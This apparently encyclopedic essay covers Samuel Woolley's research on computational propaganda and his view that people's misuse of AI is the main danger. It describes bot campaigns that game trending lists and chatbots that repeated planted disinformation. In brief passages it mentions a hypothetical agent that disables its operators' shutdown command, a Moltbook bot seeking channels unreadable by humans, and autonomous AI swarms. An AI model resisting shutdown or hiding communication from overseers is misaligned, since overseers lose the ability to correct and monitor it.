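# Samuel Woolley on AI: why he sees human misuse, not autonomous machines, as the main danger

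## Who Samuel Woolley is and how the propaganda he studies works

Samuel Woolley is a communication scholar at the University of Pittsburgh who studies how people use software, fake accounts and artificial intelligence (AI) to manipulate politics. In *The Reality Game* (2020), a book for general readers, he argues that AI is dangerous mainly because of what people do with it, rather than what it may come to do by itself.

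Much of the disagreement depends on the differences between three kinds of harm that are easily confused. *Misuse* is harm that someone intentionally causes with a tool. In 2010 activists used automated Twitter accounts to spread the claim that Martha Coakley, the Democratic candidate for a US Senate seat in heavily Catholic Massachusetts, was anti-Catholic, and the accounts worked as intended. *Negligent design* is harm that nobody intends but that happens because a tool was built or released carelessly. Microsoft's Tay, a 2016 chatbot that learned from the Twitter users it talked to, began posting racist messages after some of them fed it racist material. Those users meant harm, so the case is partly misuse, but Microsoft had released a bot that imitated strangers without preparing for what they would teach it. *Loss of control* is harm from an AI system pursuing ends that its makers and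 users did not want and cannot readily stop. In a hypothetical case, a company tells an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision) to keep a service running, and the agent disables the command that its operators would use to shut it down.

### Career and method

Woolley, who has an undergraduate degree in anthropology, came to the subject from that field and cultural studies. Around 2010 he was studying how activists in the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, tried to game message boards and social media. In 2013 he began a doctorate at the University of Washington under Philip Howard, who had been studying social media in the Arab Spring, and the two began studying bots. In *The evolution of computational propaganda*, Woolley (2020) recalls an early case, the Syrian Electronic Army, which used automated profiles to amplify support for embattled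 regimes and drown out their opponents.

Howard and Woolley studied what they called computational propaganda, the use of automation, algorithms and fake accounts to manipulate public opinion online. The definition has since broadened slightly, and the University of Pittsburgh's faculty page, *Samuel Woolley*, lists AI alongside automation and algorithms.

Woolley's *Academic Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists his later posts. He co-founded the Computational Propaganda Project at Oxford and directed its research from 2015 to 2017, and towards the end of that period he also held a fellowship at Google's think tank Jigsaw. He then founded and ran the Digital Intelligence Lab at the Institute for the Future, a think tank in Palo Alto. From 2019 he taught at the University of Texas at Austin, where he led a propaganda research lab, and in 2024 he moved to Pittsburgh to take a chair in disinformation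 studies. Yale University Press published his main scholarly book, *Manufacturing Consensus*, in 2023, and it won the Association of Internet Researchers' annual book award the following year.

As an ethnographer, Woolley learns about bots by spending time with the people who make them. For his 2018 doctoral dissertation, *Manufacturing Consensus*, which shares its title with his later book, he followed the 2016 US presidential campaign for more than nine months and interviewed over 40 people, including campaign consultants, journalists and hobbyists who built bots at home. He knocked on doors for Bernie Sanders in New York and made calls for Hillary Clinton in Detroit. He went to Donald Trump's headquarters twice, but staff turned him away. He gave his informants pseudonyms so they could talk freely.

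Before 2016, many propagandists were willing to talk to Woolley because they were proud of having beaten the system, he explained in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Samuel Woolley on Manufacturing Consensus*. Later they grew warier, and he looked for former employees on LinkedIn and spoke to people in prison for this kind of work. He and his collaborators also built some bots to understand the craft, as he recounts in Democracy Paradox's *Samuel Woolley on Bots, Artificial Intelligence, and Digital Propaganda* (2023).

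This approach helps researchers learn the intentions behind propaganda. Counting accounts can show how many of them pushed a slogan on a given day, but researchers need the person who set them up to explain what the slogan was for. Woolley considers the two kinds of research complementary.

It also gave him a more complicated picture of the bot than his favourite maxim, "there's always a person behind a bot", suggests. In the dissertation he describes the bot as a proxy. It carries out its maker's wishes, but other users and programs act on it once it is online, and it may then do things the maker never planned. Tay is one of his examples. His work has therefore covered unintended behaviour from early on, but he attributes it to simple software interacting with many users, and he says in the same pages that bots are neither sentient nor independent intelligent agents.

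### How a campaign works

A bot is any program that does an online task a person would otherwise have to do, and many bots are harmless. A political bot is a social media account that is run by software but looks like a person taking part in politics. A sockpuppet is a fake identity run by a person. In practice the two overlap. Bot makers told Woolley they could fool the platforms' detection systems by logging in by hand as little as once a month and posting a few messages themselves.

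The operator begins by collecting accounts. Some services let people automate a profile with hardly any coding, and sellers in obscure parts of the web offer old accounts. Old accounts are useful because platforms hesitate to delete a profile with years of human activity on it. The simplest bot picks messages from a spreadsheet and posts them on a timer, every ten seconds or every fifteen minutes.

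Next, the operator sets all the accounts to post the same hashtag. Several builders in the dissertation skipped profile pictures and followers at this stage because they did not expect people to look at the accounts. They were targeting the trending algorithm, which ranks topics by how much activity surrounds them. A burst of posts raises a topic's rank whether voters or a script produced it, unless the platform catches the accounts first. The topic then appears on the list of trends that the platform shows to its real users.

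Real users then see the topic in the trending list, assume that many people care about it, and pass it on. A deliberately planted falsehood (disinformation) is now being spread by people who believe it (misinformation). Reporters on tight deadlines also use trends to decide what to cover, and some embed strangers' posts without checking that the strangers are real people. When a news outlet runs the story, it gives the claim a credibility that fake accounts could not, a step Woolley calls laundering.

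He calls the result manufactured consensus, a false appearance of popularity meant to get real people and the press to take up an idea. The phrase plays on *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), in which Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky argued that elite-owned mass media steer public opinion. Woolley thinks that far more people can use the newer method, and that it is more powerful because it simulates agreement among the public.

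An example in Factal's *Samuel Woolley wants you to read to the end of this article*, from January 2020, shows how bots can reach a large audience without persuading anyone directly. Suppose one person has 10,000 bots and wants a candidate to look popular. If each bot posts the candidate's hashtag once within an hour, the platform registers 10,000 posts from what look like 10,000 supporters. If that is enough to make the hashtag trend, it reaches everyone who opens the trends page, plus the readers of any journalist who writes about it, even if no voter reads the original posts. Woolley is emphatic that operators don't use bots to argue with individual voters, nearly all of whom would ignore them: "Botnets aren't trying to get you or me to change our minds." He therefore thinks people miss the point when they say they would never fall for a bot, since a reader who would ignore a stranger's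 account may still trust the platform's list of trends.

Some of Woolley's informants worked on roughly this scale. A retired software engineer in the Midwest, whom Woolley calls Olaf, claimed to run several thousand Twitter accounts and showed him a few, some of which had posted over a million times. Olaf hoped that fame on Twitter would make him a television pundit. Most other amateurs had between ten and two hundred accounts.

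A better-documented case came to light in April 2016, when the Republican strategist Patrick Ruffini published a list of nearly 500 apparently automated accounts. They had sent almost two million tweets in a month, roughly 130 a day each. About 400,000 of the tweets concerned Trump, and some urged people who had received automated phone calls from his rival Ted Cruz to complain to the regulator. Most of the accounts had no followers, which fits the idea that such bots exist to raise totals. But one bot maker told Woolley that a smear campaign had largely failed because its newly made accounts had no followers, and so no audience.

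Candidates can join in the laundering. Trump pointed to his Twitter following as evidence of support that the polls had missed, and news outlets repeated the numbers. Around half of those followers were fake or otherwise suspect, according to analyses that Woolley cites. Clinton had a similar share, according to some reports.

This kind of propaganda doesn't depend on clever software, or even on software at all. By 2020, after more than 80 interviews in a year, Woolley and his colleagues were describing a move from crude bots to paid "nano-influencers", people with fewer than 10,000 followers whose neighbours know and trust them. One group claimed to manage more than three million small-scale influencers during that year's US election. In India, volunteers for the ruling BJP posted the party's messages by hand in vast numbers of WhatsApp groups. Full automation remains mostly a prospect.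 In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous groups of AI agents were running influence operations at scale, though the components were becoming easier to get.

### How much of it is there?

In a review of *Samuel Woolley, Manufacturing Consensus*, Park (2026) admires the portraits of people in the influence trade but raises the main complaint about Woolley's method, that without bot counts a reader can hardly judge how large these campaigns are compared with genuine political movements. Park would have liked the anecdotes checked against bot-detection data. The objection is especially strong because people who sell influence, or are proud of it, have reasons to exaggerate. Woolley himself told Hendrix that he met a lot of bragging and had to sift through it. Such interviews are good evidence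 of what operators were trying to do and how they went about it, but weak evidence of how well they succeeded.

Woolley concedes much of this. He states in his dissertation that its findings are not generalizable and that he makes no causal inferences. But he also writes there that bots gave Trump an air of legitimacy that "undoubtedly had effect throughout his campaign", and that bots built by ordinary citizens accounted for the largest share of propaganda in the election. Forty interviews cannot establish either claim. One of his sources, a Republican Party employee, confirmed that campaigns at every level used bots but considered this a waste of money, because "likes and retweets don't equal votes."

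Woolley thinks that whether propaganda changed an election is the wrong question, because anonymous accounts and countless separate online communities make it unanswerable. He would rather ask what happened to particular groups. Governments and their supporters in countries such as Turkey, Libya and Myanmar have used bots and sockpuppets against journalists and activists, and some of the targets have left the platforms as a result. This effect is visible without modeling a national vote, but it comes from harassment and doesn't show how often a manufactured trend persuades the public. In his literature review *Bots and Computational Propaganda*, Woolley acknowledged that research showing large offline effects from bots "remains slim".

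Other researchers have since measured part of how this propaganda works. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University, who studied a Russian campaign that invented stories about the extravagance of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. One story claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, so the researchers could compare the share of X posts about him that also mentioned Cartier in the weeks before and after the story appeared. Across 11 such stories, each made up on average about 8% of all conversation about Zelenskyy in the following week.

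Linvill's interpretation, which is close to Woolley's, is that the campaign aimed to change what people talk about, partly so that policymakers would mistake the talk for public opinion. The figure puts a number on that change and shows that a campaign's scale can sometimes be measured. But it measures only attention, and a simple keyword count would include people who repeated a story to mock it. The Russians also relied mainly on influencers to plant their stories, whereas Woolley's classic case relies on bots. The technique requires a word that nobody was using before, so it would be much harder to apply to a slogan that real supporters were already posting, such as #MAGA, one of the hashtags that bots amplified in 2016.

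## The argument of The Reality Game: people, not smart machines

*The Reality Game* came out in January 2020, at the start of a US election year. It has chapters on AI, virtual reality and deepfakes (video, images or audio made or altered by AI to show something that did not happen). Woolley doesn't set out his case as a formal argument, but the book and the interviews he gave about it contain one with four steps:

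1. Every bot has a person behind it. Software has no political aims, so when a thousand accounts smear a candidate, someone wanted the candidate smeared.
2. The propaganda campaigns that alarmed people up to 2016 ran on crude bots. Advanced AI had almost nothing to do with them.
3. People build their own values into the tools they make, often without noticing, and those values affect what the tools do and whom they harm.
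4. People are therefore responsible for the harm, and preventing it is a job for those who make, use and regulate the tools.

The claim about crude bots is a finding about particular events, and better software could make it out of date. The other steps in the argument are general claims about technology, which Woolley applies to future tools as well as to the bots of 2016.

### The bot as a proxy

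Woolley states the first step most bluntly in *The Reality Game*, where he writes that tools "are not sentient—they do not act on their own" (quoted in Open Letters Review's *The Reality Game by Samuel Woolley*). In an earlier article for Quartz, *Bots aren't just service tools*, he called bots "just tools, conduits for human communication".

Woolley is less blunt in his dissertation, which describes the bot as a proxy that can depart from its maker's plans. A builder he calls Harry told him that makers build functions into a bot and then give up most of their control over what it does. Woolley concludes that makers are responsible for a bot's behaviour "to a degree".

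One bot owner Woolley met shows why he wanted a term for something between a tool and an independent agent. The owner was a retired software developer on the East Coast whose accounts posted about conservative politics every three to five minutes, day and night. Woolley traced him through the ownership records of websites listed in the accounts' profiles. The man then put his real name on the accounts and announced that he was a person, not a bot. He saw the accounts as extensions of himself.

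The other was an educator and software engineer in Chicago, whom Woolley calls Pan. He had built a bot that posted facts about nuclear weapons from a public database, and he did not pass it off as human. It had more than 50,000 followers. Pan told Woolley that a bot carries all its maker's biases, but that people overlook them because they think of a bot as mechanical and therefore innocent. The first step of the argument therefore matters in practice, because if the public treats a bot as an independent machine, the person behind it can more easily escape blame. Pan's bot is also one of Woolley's reasons for opposing a ban on all bots, since the same kind of program can be used to inform people or deceive them.

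Some cases are harder to reconcile with this argument. *Botifesto* (Woolley, boyd and colleagues, 2016) discusses the Random Darknet Shopper, a bot that Swiss artists programmed to spend $100 in bitcoin each week on random purchases from an online black market. It bought MDMA pills, and the police seized them along with the laptop that ran the bot. The artists said they took responsibility for what it did, but the prosecutor dropped the charges because of the public interest in the questions the artwork raised. Another bot, which produced semi-random text and belonged to a man in Amsterdam, issued a death threat on Twitter. He deleted the bot and said he had no idea who should be held responsible. Woolley and his co-authors thought somebody was still responsible, but that responsibility for such bots was "complicated", partly because some makers deliberately program them to do things nobody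 can predict.

The claim that tools don't act on their own is plausible only if it means that a bot has no purposes except those people gave it. Woolley's own examples contradict the stronger claim that a bot does only what its maker intended. The Swiss artists could at least have guessed that random shopping on a black market might turn up drugs, but the owner in Amsterdam seems to have been surprised. Being responsible for a bot is also different from being able to control it.

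### Crude bots and inflated claims about AI

Woolley's evidence for the second step comes from his own research. On page 84 of the book, in a passage that appears in Information Today's *An Internet Pioneer Delivers an Orwellian Warning in a Timely New Book* (2020), he writes that smart AI tools played "little to no role in manipulating political conversation" during the Brexit referendum, the contest between Trump and Clinton, and the Crimea crisis. The bots that did play a part were simple programs for boosting likes and followers, spreading links, gaming trends and trolling opponents. Woolley sometimes found hundreds of fake users with the same stock photograph.

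Many of the people Woolley had talked to believed otherwise. In *We're fighting fake news AI bots by using more AI* (2020), an article for MIT Technology Review, he writes that they thought machine learning let political bots learn from their surroundings and hold sophisticated conversations.

Propagandists had good reasons to use cruder methods. A bot that only has to push up a hashtag's count doesn't need to convince anyone that it is human. And where conversation did matter, AI wasn't yet good enough. In his 2020 literature review, Woolley reported that even the most advanced bots had trouble with emotion, humour and sarcasm, which made them easier to spot than accounts that combined automation with a human operator. Those were limits of the software of the time, and later systems might not share them.

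The page 84 claim has limits even for the period it covers. Woolley generalized from the campaigns he had studied, and an ethnographer may never meet the operators who hide best. He was also writing about political conversation on social media, which leaves out much of the advertising business. The Independent reports that the data firm Cambridge Analytica used machine learning during the 2016 election to send voters different messages based on predictions about their psychology. This is compatible with Woolley's finding about bots, but it doesn't show that the advertisements changed the result, though some people have called AI tools decisive in Trump's victory.

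He was just as sceptical of the hope that AI would clean up propaganda. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, suggested to Congress that AI would be at the forefront of the company's efforts. But an anonymous source at Facebook told Woolley that the company hired outside consultants and tried many things to see what would work.

Woolley's position is milder than the full headline of the MIT Technology Review article, which calls fighting AI bots with more AI "a mistake". In an interview that accompanies a book excerpt in The Economist's *Digital disinformation is destroying society but we can fight back*, he said groups in Mexico and Ukraine had successfully used bots to detect and expose malicious political bots. He expected AI to be useful against disinformation, including disinformation made with AI, but he objected to relying on it. He wanted people to work alongside the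 software, companies to be open about how they used it, and safeguards to stop anyone from turning defensive tools into weapons.

### Why he expected smarter tools to make things worse

Woolley still took AI seriously. He told Factal that the book was about preventing the misuse of far more powerful technology, which people wrongly thought was used in 2016 but which propagandists might use later. In the excerpt in The Economist, he compares propaganda with email fraud, which progressed from clumsy letters about Nigerian princes to sophisticated phishing. Better methods made fraudsters more effective, but people were still responsible for the fraud, and Woolley expected propaganda to develop in the same way.

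Some of the changes had already begun. AI could now generate a different face for every fake account, so investigators could no longer count on finding reused stock photographs. Viewers could once recognize a deepfake because the person in it never blinked, but newer programs had fixed that. Machine-learning bots were starting to appear in discussions of contentious political events. Operators were also making "their people act more like bots, and their bots more like people" to confuse the platforms' detection systems.

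Woolley predicted that deepfakes would spread as they got cheaper and more of the people he had been studying could afford them. But he acknowledged that many of the doctored clips going viral at the time were made with basic editing programs such as iMovie and Photoshop.

### Careless builders as well as malicious users

The third step turns from the people who run propaganda campaigns to those who build the technology, who can bias it without meaning to. In the Texas Observer interview *The Internet Broke Democracy. To Fix It, Design for Human Rights*, Woolley said, "People encode their own values into bots, AI systems, and algorithms." He explained that if only white men label the examples from which a machine-learning system learns, the system will probably be biased towards white men.

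He makes a similar argument about social media. In the book he says that propagandists used the platforms as they were designed to be used, to amplify information and generate trends. He thinks the companies should have foreseen this and had plenty of warnings, including the rumours and political attacks that people spread online during the Arab Spring in 2011 and the Mexican election in 2012. He told the Texas Observer that the platforms had grown too fast, and with too much focus on profit, to deal with the problem effectively.

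An example from Woolley's fieldwork shows how much a platform's design matters. A bot builder he calls Mayer said she could run several thousand accounts on Twitter but was lucky if she could maintain 15 on Facebook. Twitter had deliberately made it easy for outside programmers to connect their software to the site, while Facebook was much more closed. This is one person's estimate, but it compares what the same operator could do under each site's rules.

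Facebook's barriers to bots didn't stop propaganda from a page that real people had chosen to follow. Russian operatives ran the page, called Heart of Texas, and attracted followers with ordinary posts before turning to extreme material against Muslims. Texans then came to a street protest that the Russians had in effect organized.

In the MIT Technology Review article, as quoted in OODA Loop's *We're fighting fake news AI bots by using more AI* (2020), Woolley tells readers to worry less about machines with humanlike intelligence than about "humans who are not smart about how they build machines". The line follows from this concern with builders, though it can sound like a simple dismissal of AI risk. He is criticizing careless people here rather than malicious ones. The publisher's description of the book, Hachette Book Group's *The Reality Game*, also warns about inventions "built without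 regard" for their consequences.

Woolley also worries about negligent design, so "misuse" alone is too narrow a label for his view. In his account of social media, the two combine when a company builds a system that rewards bursts of activity without considering who might fake them, and a propagandist then fakes them.

In this line, though, Woolley is only comparing two fears, not arguing that humanlike machines are impossible or harmless. Since the article is about propaganda bots, he probably meant software that could pass for a person on social media. He wasn't responding to technical arguments about whether people could control a much more capable AI system. In 2026 he did write about the singularity, the supposed point at which machines improve themselves beyond human control. The two fears can also go together, because a careless builder can do more damage with a more capable machine.

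### What he wanted people to do

Woolley's first remedy is to consider democracy and human rights while designing a product, instead of repairing the damage after release. He and the game designer Jane McGonigal created the Ethical Operating System, a set of guidelines and prompts in the form of a game. It is meant to get technology designers to think about what could go wrong, starting before they build a product and continuing through its launch.

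Despite the toolkit's name, he prefers to talk about human rights. He told Factal that technology companies had used the language of ethics to obscure what they were doing, and that people can disagree about what is ethical in a way they can't about human rights. That seems too optimistic, because rights can conflict. *Botifesto* recognizes that American free-speech law favours preserving bots as a form of speech, but that bots can drown out other people. A designer committed to human rights still has to decide whose speech to limit.

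Woolley also argued that new laws should make it more clearly illegal for social media companies to sell advertisements that target minorities with politically charged falsehoods. When Google and Facebook tightened their own rules on political advertising, propagandists began moving to smaller sites with little or no regulation, which suggests that rules at a few large companies are not enough. He was more cautious about antitrust action because he feared politicians would break up the technology giants before making them pay compensation and hand over data, which could let the companies escape responsibility.

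Woolley told the Texas Observer that he was encouraged by moves in California and Washington state to ban malicious bots. But in his literature review, published later in 2020, he wrote that many recent policies fell short because neither governments nor technology companies were clear about what counted as bot traffic, or whether all of it was harmful.

Other proposals were meant to strengthen the people who could resist propaganda. Because technology companies were luring engineers away with high pay, Woolley wanted universities to create programmes for public-interest technologists. His model was public-interest law, which the Ford Foundation and others had helped to establish. He supported labour organizing at technology companies, where employees told him that their concerns often went unheard. He also thought that independent journalism needed far more money and that schools needed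 to teach critical thinking better. Media literacy programmes, in his view, should also address the causes of polarization and hate, such as trauma and the need to belong.

The design remedies work better against careless builders than against malicious users. The Ethical Operating System may show a well-meaning engineer how others could abuse a product, but someone who sells bot armies already knows. Woolley has to rely on other defenses against that person, including laws, platforms that are harder to exploit, and journalists and citizens who are harder to fool. Many of these defenses would take years to build, and he expected the smarter tools to arrive soon.

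## What Woolley has said since generative AI arrived, and how it has held up

By 2024 anyone with an internet connection could use generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request, and many experts expected it to overwhelm that year's elections with convincing fakes. Woolley and Dean Jackson, a researcher on democracy and technology, wrote an essay for the *Journal of Democracy* after those elections. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (Jackson and Woolley, 2025) argues that the public should now worry less about fake videos and more about slower changes. It was published in Spanish in April 2026 as *Los peligros reales de la IA para la democracia*. The two also published a companion article in The Guardian on 9 October 2025 about how AI threatens elections, and discussed the essay on a Review of Democracy podcast, *Will AI Crack the Foundations of Democracy?* (2025).

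The fakes did appear in 2024. Chatbots impersonated politicians, campaigns used cartoon avatars to improve their candidates' image, and people made fake intimate pictures of women running for office. Some videos showed dead national leaders endorsing candidates. But Jackson and Woolley think events supported the sceptics, who had doubted that cheap, fast content would help propagandists much. The internet was already saturated, so more material made little difference, and nobody needs sophisticated technology to persuade people of what they already believe.

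This is the two authors' judgement, not a measurement, and they are cautious about it. They write that in January 2025 it was still hard to say how much had happened. They also see campaigns quietly using AI to analyse data and target messages, which may help them single out undecided voters in later elections. Still, Woolley's emphasis has changed since 2020, when he expected better tools to make propagandists more effective, as they had made email fraudsters.

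### Three slower dangers

Jackson and Woolley worry more about dangers that are years or decades away and that come from companies and governments adopting AI without enough thought.

One concern is that AI will replace communication between politicians and the public. Officials in a representative democracy need to hear from the people they govern, and software can pose as those people. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments in 2017 on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally, it received 22 million. About a third came from automated accounts created by telecommunications companies, and another third from one computer science student. Generative AI makes this kind of manipulation easier to expand and refine.

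Some people substitute software for citizens without meaning to deceive anyone. In 2024 a candidate for Pennsylvania's legislature used an AI system to phone voters. The system's creator imagined officials using such chatbots to collect and analyse public opinion. As fewer people respond to polls, some observers expect researchers to fill the gaps with AI-generated guesses about hypothetical voters.

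Even accurate guesses would leave out deliberation. When researchers brought 500 American voters together to discuss divisive issues such as immigration, the voters' views moved closer together and they became less hostile to the other party. Jackson and Woolley reason that legislators who rely on data about voters will become more rigid. The experiments showed that discussion can soften people's opinions, but they didn't test whether relying on such data makes legislators more rigid.

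The next danger is that economic inequality could weaken democracy, which would then allow more inequality. In the theory that Jackson and Woolley draw on, wealthy elites tolerate demands for redistribution because they need an educated workforce, and unions give workers some bargaining power. If AI replaces skilled workers, the owners of capital earn more and have less reason to listen. Elections might continue, but the government would no longer have to answer to most voters.

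Recent studies support part of this chain, finding that inequality strongly predicts democratic decline even in old democracies. The claim that AI will greatly increase inequality is a forecast. Jackson and Woolley cite Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who thinks AI could replace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. That fits poorly with their own description of AI as a technology of uncertain usefulness, since a tool that works badly would not replace many people for long. They partly avoid the problem by asking what happens when elites *believe* that AI can replace workers, because employers can dismiss people even if that belief is mistaken.

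The last danger they describe is a shortage of trustworthy information. Chatbots run on large language models, which learn from articles that other people paid to produce. When a chatbot answers a question, the reader has less reason to visit the original site, and the publisher loses income. If a newsroom then closes, the chatbot can't replace it, because it doesn't interview witnesses. Chegg, an educational technology company, is suing Google, claiming that the AI summaries at the top of search results have reduced visits to its site. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for using its articles and may be paid, but Jackson and Woolley fear that local papers without its resources will get nothing.

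A few technology companies would also gain more control over public debate. Social media firms choose which posts people see, but users still write most of them. A chatbot writes the answer itself, and its owner's decisions about training and instructions affect that answer. The essay's examples are Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which answered unrelated questions with a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in South Africa, and the Chinese model DeepSeek, which refused to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

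In 2016 Woolley was looking for people who hid behind fake accounts, but many of the people he worries about now are executives, investors and officials who act openly and often legally. People can damage local newspapers without meaning to, so much of the harm is closer to negligent design than to misuse. However, Jackson and Woolley also accuse some rich technologists of wanting to replace democratic government.

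Woolley still holds people responsible, as he did in his earlier work. Jackson and Woolley describe government by machines as government by whoever owns the machines. They call AI a "normal technology", a phrase from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is transformative but that people and institutions set the pace at which it spreads. Jackson and Woolley's remedies therefore depend on political decisions, such as slower adoption by governments, human rights audits, taxes and labour policies that reduce inequality, and support for journalism. They think there is no political will to act on ideas that already exist.

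They distinguish all of this from warnings about uncontrollable AI, which they consider a real risk but one that is often sensationalized. They compare governing AI to driving, which requires watching both the car in front and the long downhill bend beyond it. The essay is about the longer-term problems, and they don't examine the technical arguments for expecting a loss of control.

### Moltbook and the singularity

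Moltbook, a social site where AI agents post, comment and vote, opened in late January 2026. It attracted almost two million bots, according to the Cascade Institute's *What we can learn about AI from Moltbook*. They posted complaints about their human owners, discussed whether they were conscious and founded religions. One posted a call for private spaces where nobody, "not the server, not even the humans", could read what agents told each other, Fortune (2026) reported. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the site "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. Musk thought it was the start of the singularity.

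Woolley replied on 10 February in The Guardian's *No, the human-robot singularity isn't here* (2026), making two claims "with near certainty". The first was that Moltbook was nothing new. For decades, people have built bots that talk to each other and designed them to make outlandish, even frightening, claims. The second was that neither the singularity nor artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, had arrived. He wrote that most researchers thought neither was "remotely close".

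He also argued that hype about such machines helps to raise AI companies' valuations and increase the power of states, and he again drew on the idea of AI as normal technology. He still approved of Amodei's call to govern AI.

Woolley's first claim is a good answer to anyone who took the posts at face value. As Fortune noted, people may have written some of the most sensational ones, or prompted bots to write them. When a bot founds a religion, it makes sense to ask who set the bot up and what they told it to do. But the claim is less convincing about the software. The simplest bots of 2016 posted messages from a spreadsheet. An AI agent can use software tools to carry out tasks for its owner, so a message from another agent might affect what it does outside the site. That would be new even if every conversation on Moltbook was staged.

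The claim about AGI relies on what other researchers believed, and AI's progress during the rest of 2026 has made it harder to defend. Woolley's complaint about hype doesn't depend on that claim, because companies can exaggerate even a technology that is advancing quickly.

### A fake student and the chatbots that believed him

The US midterm elections of November 2026 tested Woolley's claim that the main danger is people misusing AI. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X in which a man said he was a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, and accused him of misconduct. The accusation was false, and the video was probably AI-generated. The man whose identity it used said he was not the person in it, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026).

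Jessica Brandt writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that more than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account. Independent researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had made a similar false accusation against Minnesota Governor Tim Walz during the previous election.

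The next morning NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, tested several AI tools. When asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did the AI summary in Google's search results, which cited pages that didn't mention it. Brandt attributes this to a data void, a gap that opens when a claim is so new that nobody has published reliable information about it. The software then finds mostly what the propagandists planted.

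This is the laundering that Woolley described, except that a chatbot took the journalist's role. But misuse explains only part of what happened. Storm-1516 intended harm, though Brandt thinks the Russians may have benefited from the chatbots without targeting them. Google and Microsoft did not intend harm. Both companies had announced election safeguards in September, and their part in the episode looks like negligent design.

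Other chatbots have the same weakness. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study commissioned by the Global Disinformation Index, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their 128 answers. The researchers were looking for data voids, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users would see such claims.

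Americans were using AI against Talarico too. In June a conservative nonprofit released several AI-generated advertisements that skewed his words and positions, as Tuquero reported in *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims* (2026). These cases show that people used AI to mislead voters, but not whether it changed any votes. View counts can't measure that, and Brandt was writing the day before the election.

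### Attention and votes

Storm-1516 was also behind the invented stories about Zelenskyy's extravagance. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that the group has links to Russian military intelligence and probably includes former employees of Yevgeny Prigozhin's troll factory.

*State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) gives the full design and results of the study of those stories. For each of the 11, they examined the week of its release and the four weeks on either side, for a total of 99 observations. They measured the share of X posts about Zelenskyy or his wife that contained a story's keywords, the share that implied he was corrupt, and the share of Google searches about him that contained the keywords. Their model gives each story its own baseline and estimates the average rise above it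 in each week from the release onwards.

| | Posts with keywords | Posts implying corruption | Searches with keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | under 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Release week | +7.6 points | +6.8 points | +5.3 points |
| One week later | +0.9 points | no clear change | +2.5 points |
| Two weeks later | no clear change | no clear change | +0.8 points |

The corruption measure helps answer the objection that people may repeat a story only to mock it. The researchers had a language model sort 40,000 posts into those that implied corruption, those that debunked it and those that did neither. Debunking made up less than 0.4% of the posts, although fact-checkers had examined nearly every story, often quickly. But the model missed about two in five of the posts that human reviewers thought implied corruption. That would mostly make the totals too low, but if the model detected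 the Russian stories more easily than other accusations, the results would exaggerate the rise.

Each story soon faded, so the operation kept releasing new ones. Warren and colleagues estimate that over 18 months the share of posts implying corruption was about a tenth higher than it would otherwise have been. The estimate assumes that no other news about Zelenskyy's finances coincided with the releases.

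Bots don't seem to explain the result. French government investigators who examined 77 Storm-1516 stories did not find widespread use of bots, and Warren and colleagues' results held when they removed the accounts with the fewest followers. Their study didn't test what AI contributed.

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, examined that question by studying a propaganda site with ties to Russia that had adopted generative AI. According to Schroeder and colleagues' summary, the site published more articles after the change, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. Generative AI saves the propagandist work, but publishing more articles doesn't by itself attract more readers, which was Jackson and Woolley's point about volume.

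Researchers who looked for effects on votes have found none. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues note in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) that 1% of users saw 70% of the material in Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, and that there were no detectable effects on opinions or turnout. Warren and colleagues accept such findings but think they may understate the impact. Those studies compared people who had seen the original messages with people who had not, so they could miss effects on people who heard the story second-hand.

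A campaign might also work through politicians who mistake the talk it generates for public opinion. Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene linked to the invented story about Zelenskyy's yachts while attacking those who voted to fund Ukraine, but this doesn't show that the story changed how she voted. An indirect effect on elections is plausible, but nobody has yet demonstrated one.

### How much the software decides

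Woolley's maxim that there is always a person behind a bot would need more qualification if AI agents could run a campaign themselves. In their 2025 paper, Schroeder and colleagues warn of malicious AI swarms, groups of agents that keep stable identities and memories and pursue a shared goal with little human oversight. The agents would vary what they wrote and adapt to people's reactions, and could test a huge number of small changes to a message and spread the ones that worked.

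The October 2026 paper on Africa found no clear evidence of fully autonomous campaigns at scale. It describes four levels of AI use, in order of increasing autonomy. At the first level, people use AI to write or translate messages. At the second, they direct a set of AI personas with different identities. At the third, agents change their messages and targets according to what works, with less supervision. At the fourth, agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and divide the work among themselves.

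Schroeder and colleagues think campaigns that combine people and AI are the more immediate danger, because people supply local knowledge, trusted accounts and political judgement. Language models are also weaker in many African languages, which limits both automated propaganda and the automated systems meant to detect it.

Much of the research on more autonomous campaigns uses simulations. *IO Factory* (2026) simulates whole influence campaigns, with the audience's trust in a source or support for a policy as a variable in the program. Researchers can use it to trace how a campaign unfolds and compare designs, but not to learn how real people would respond.

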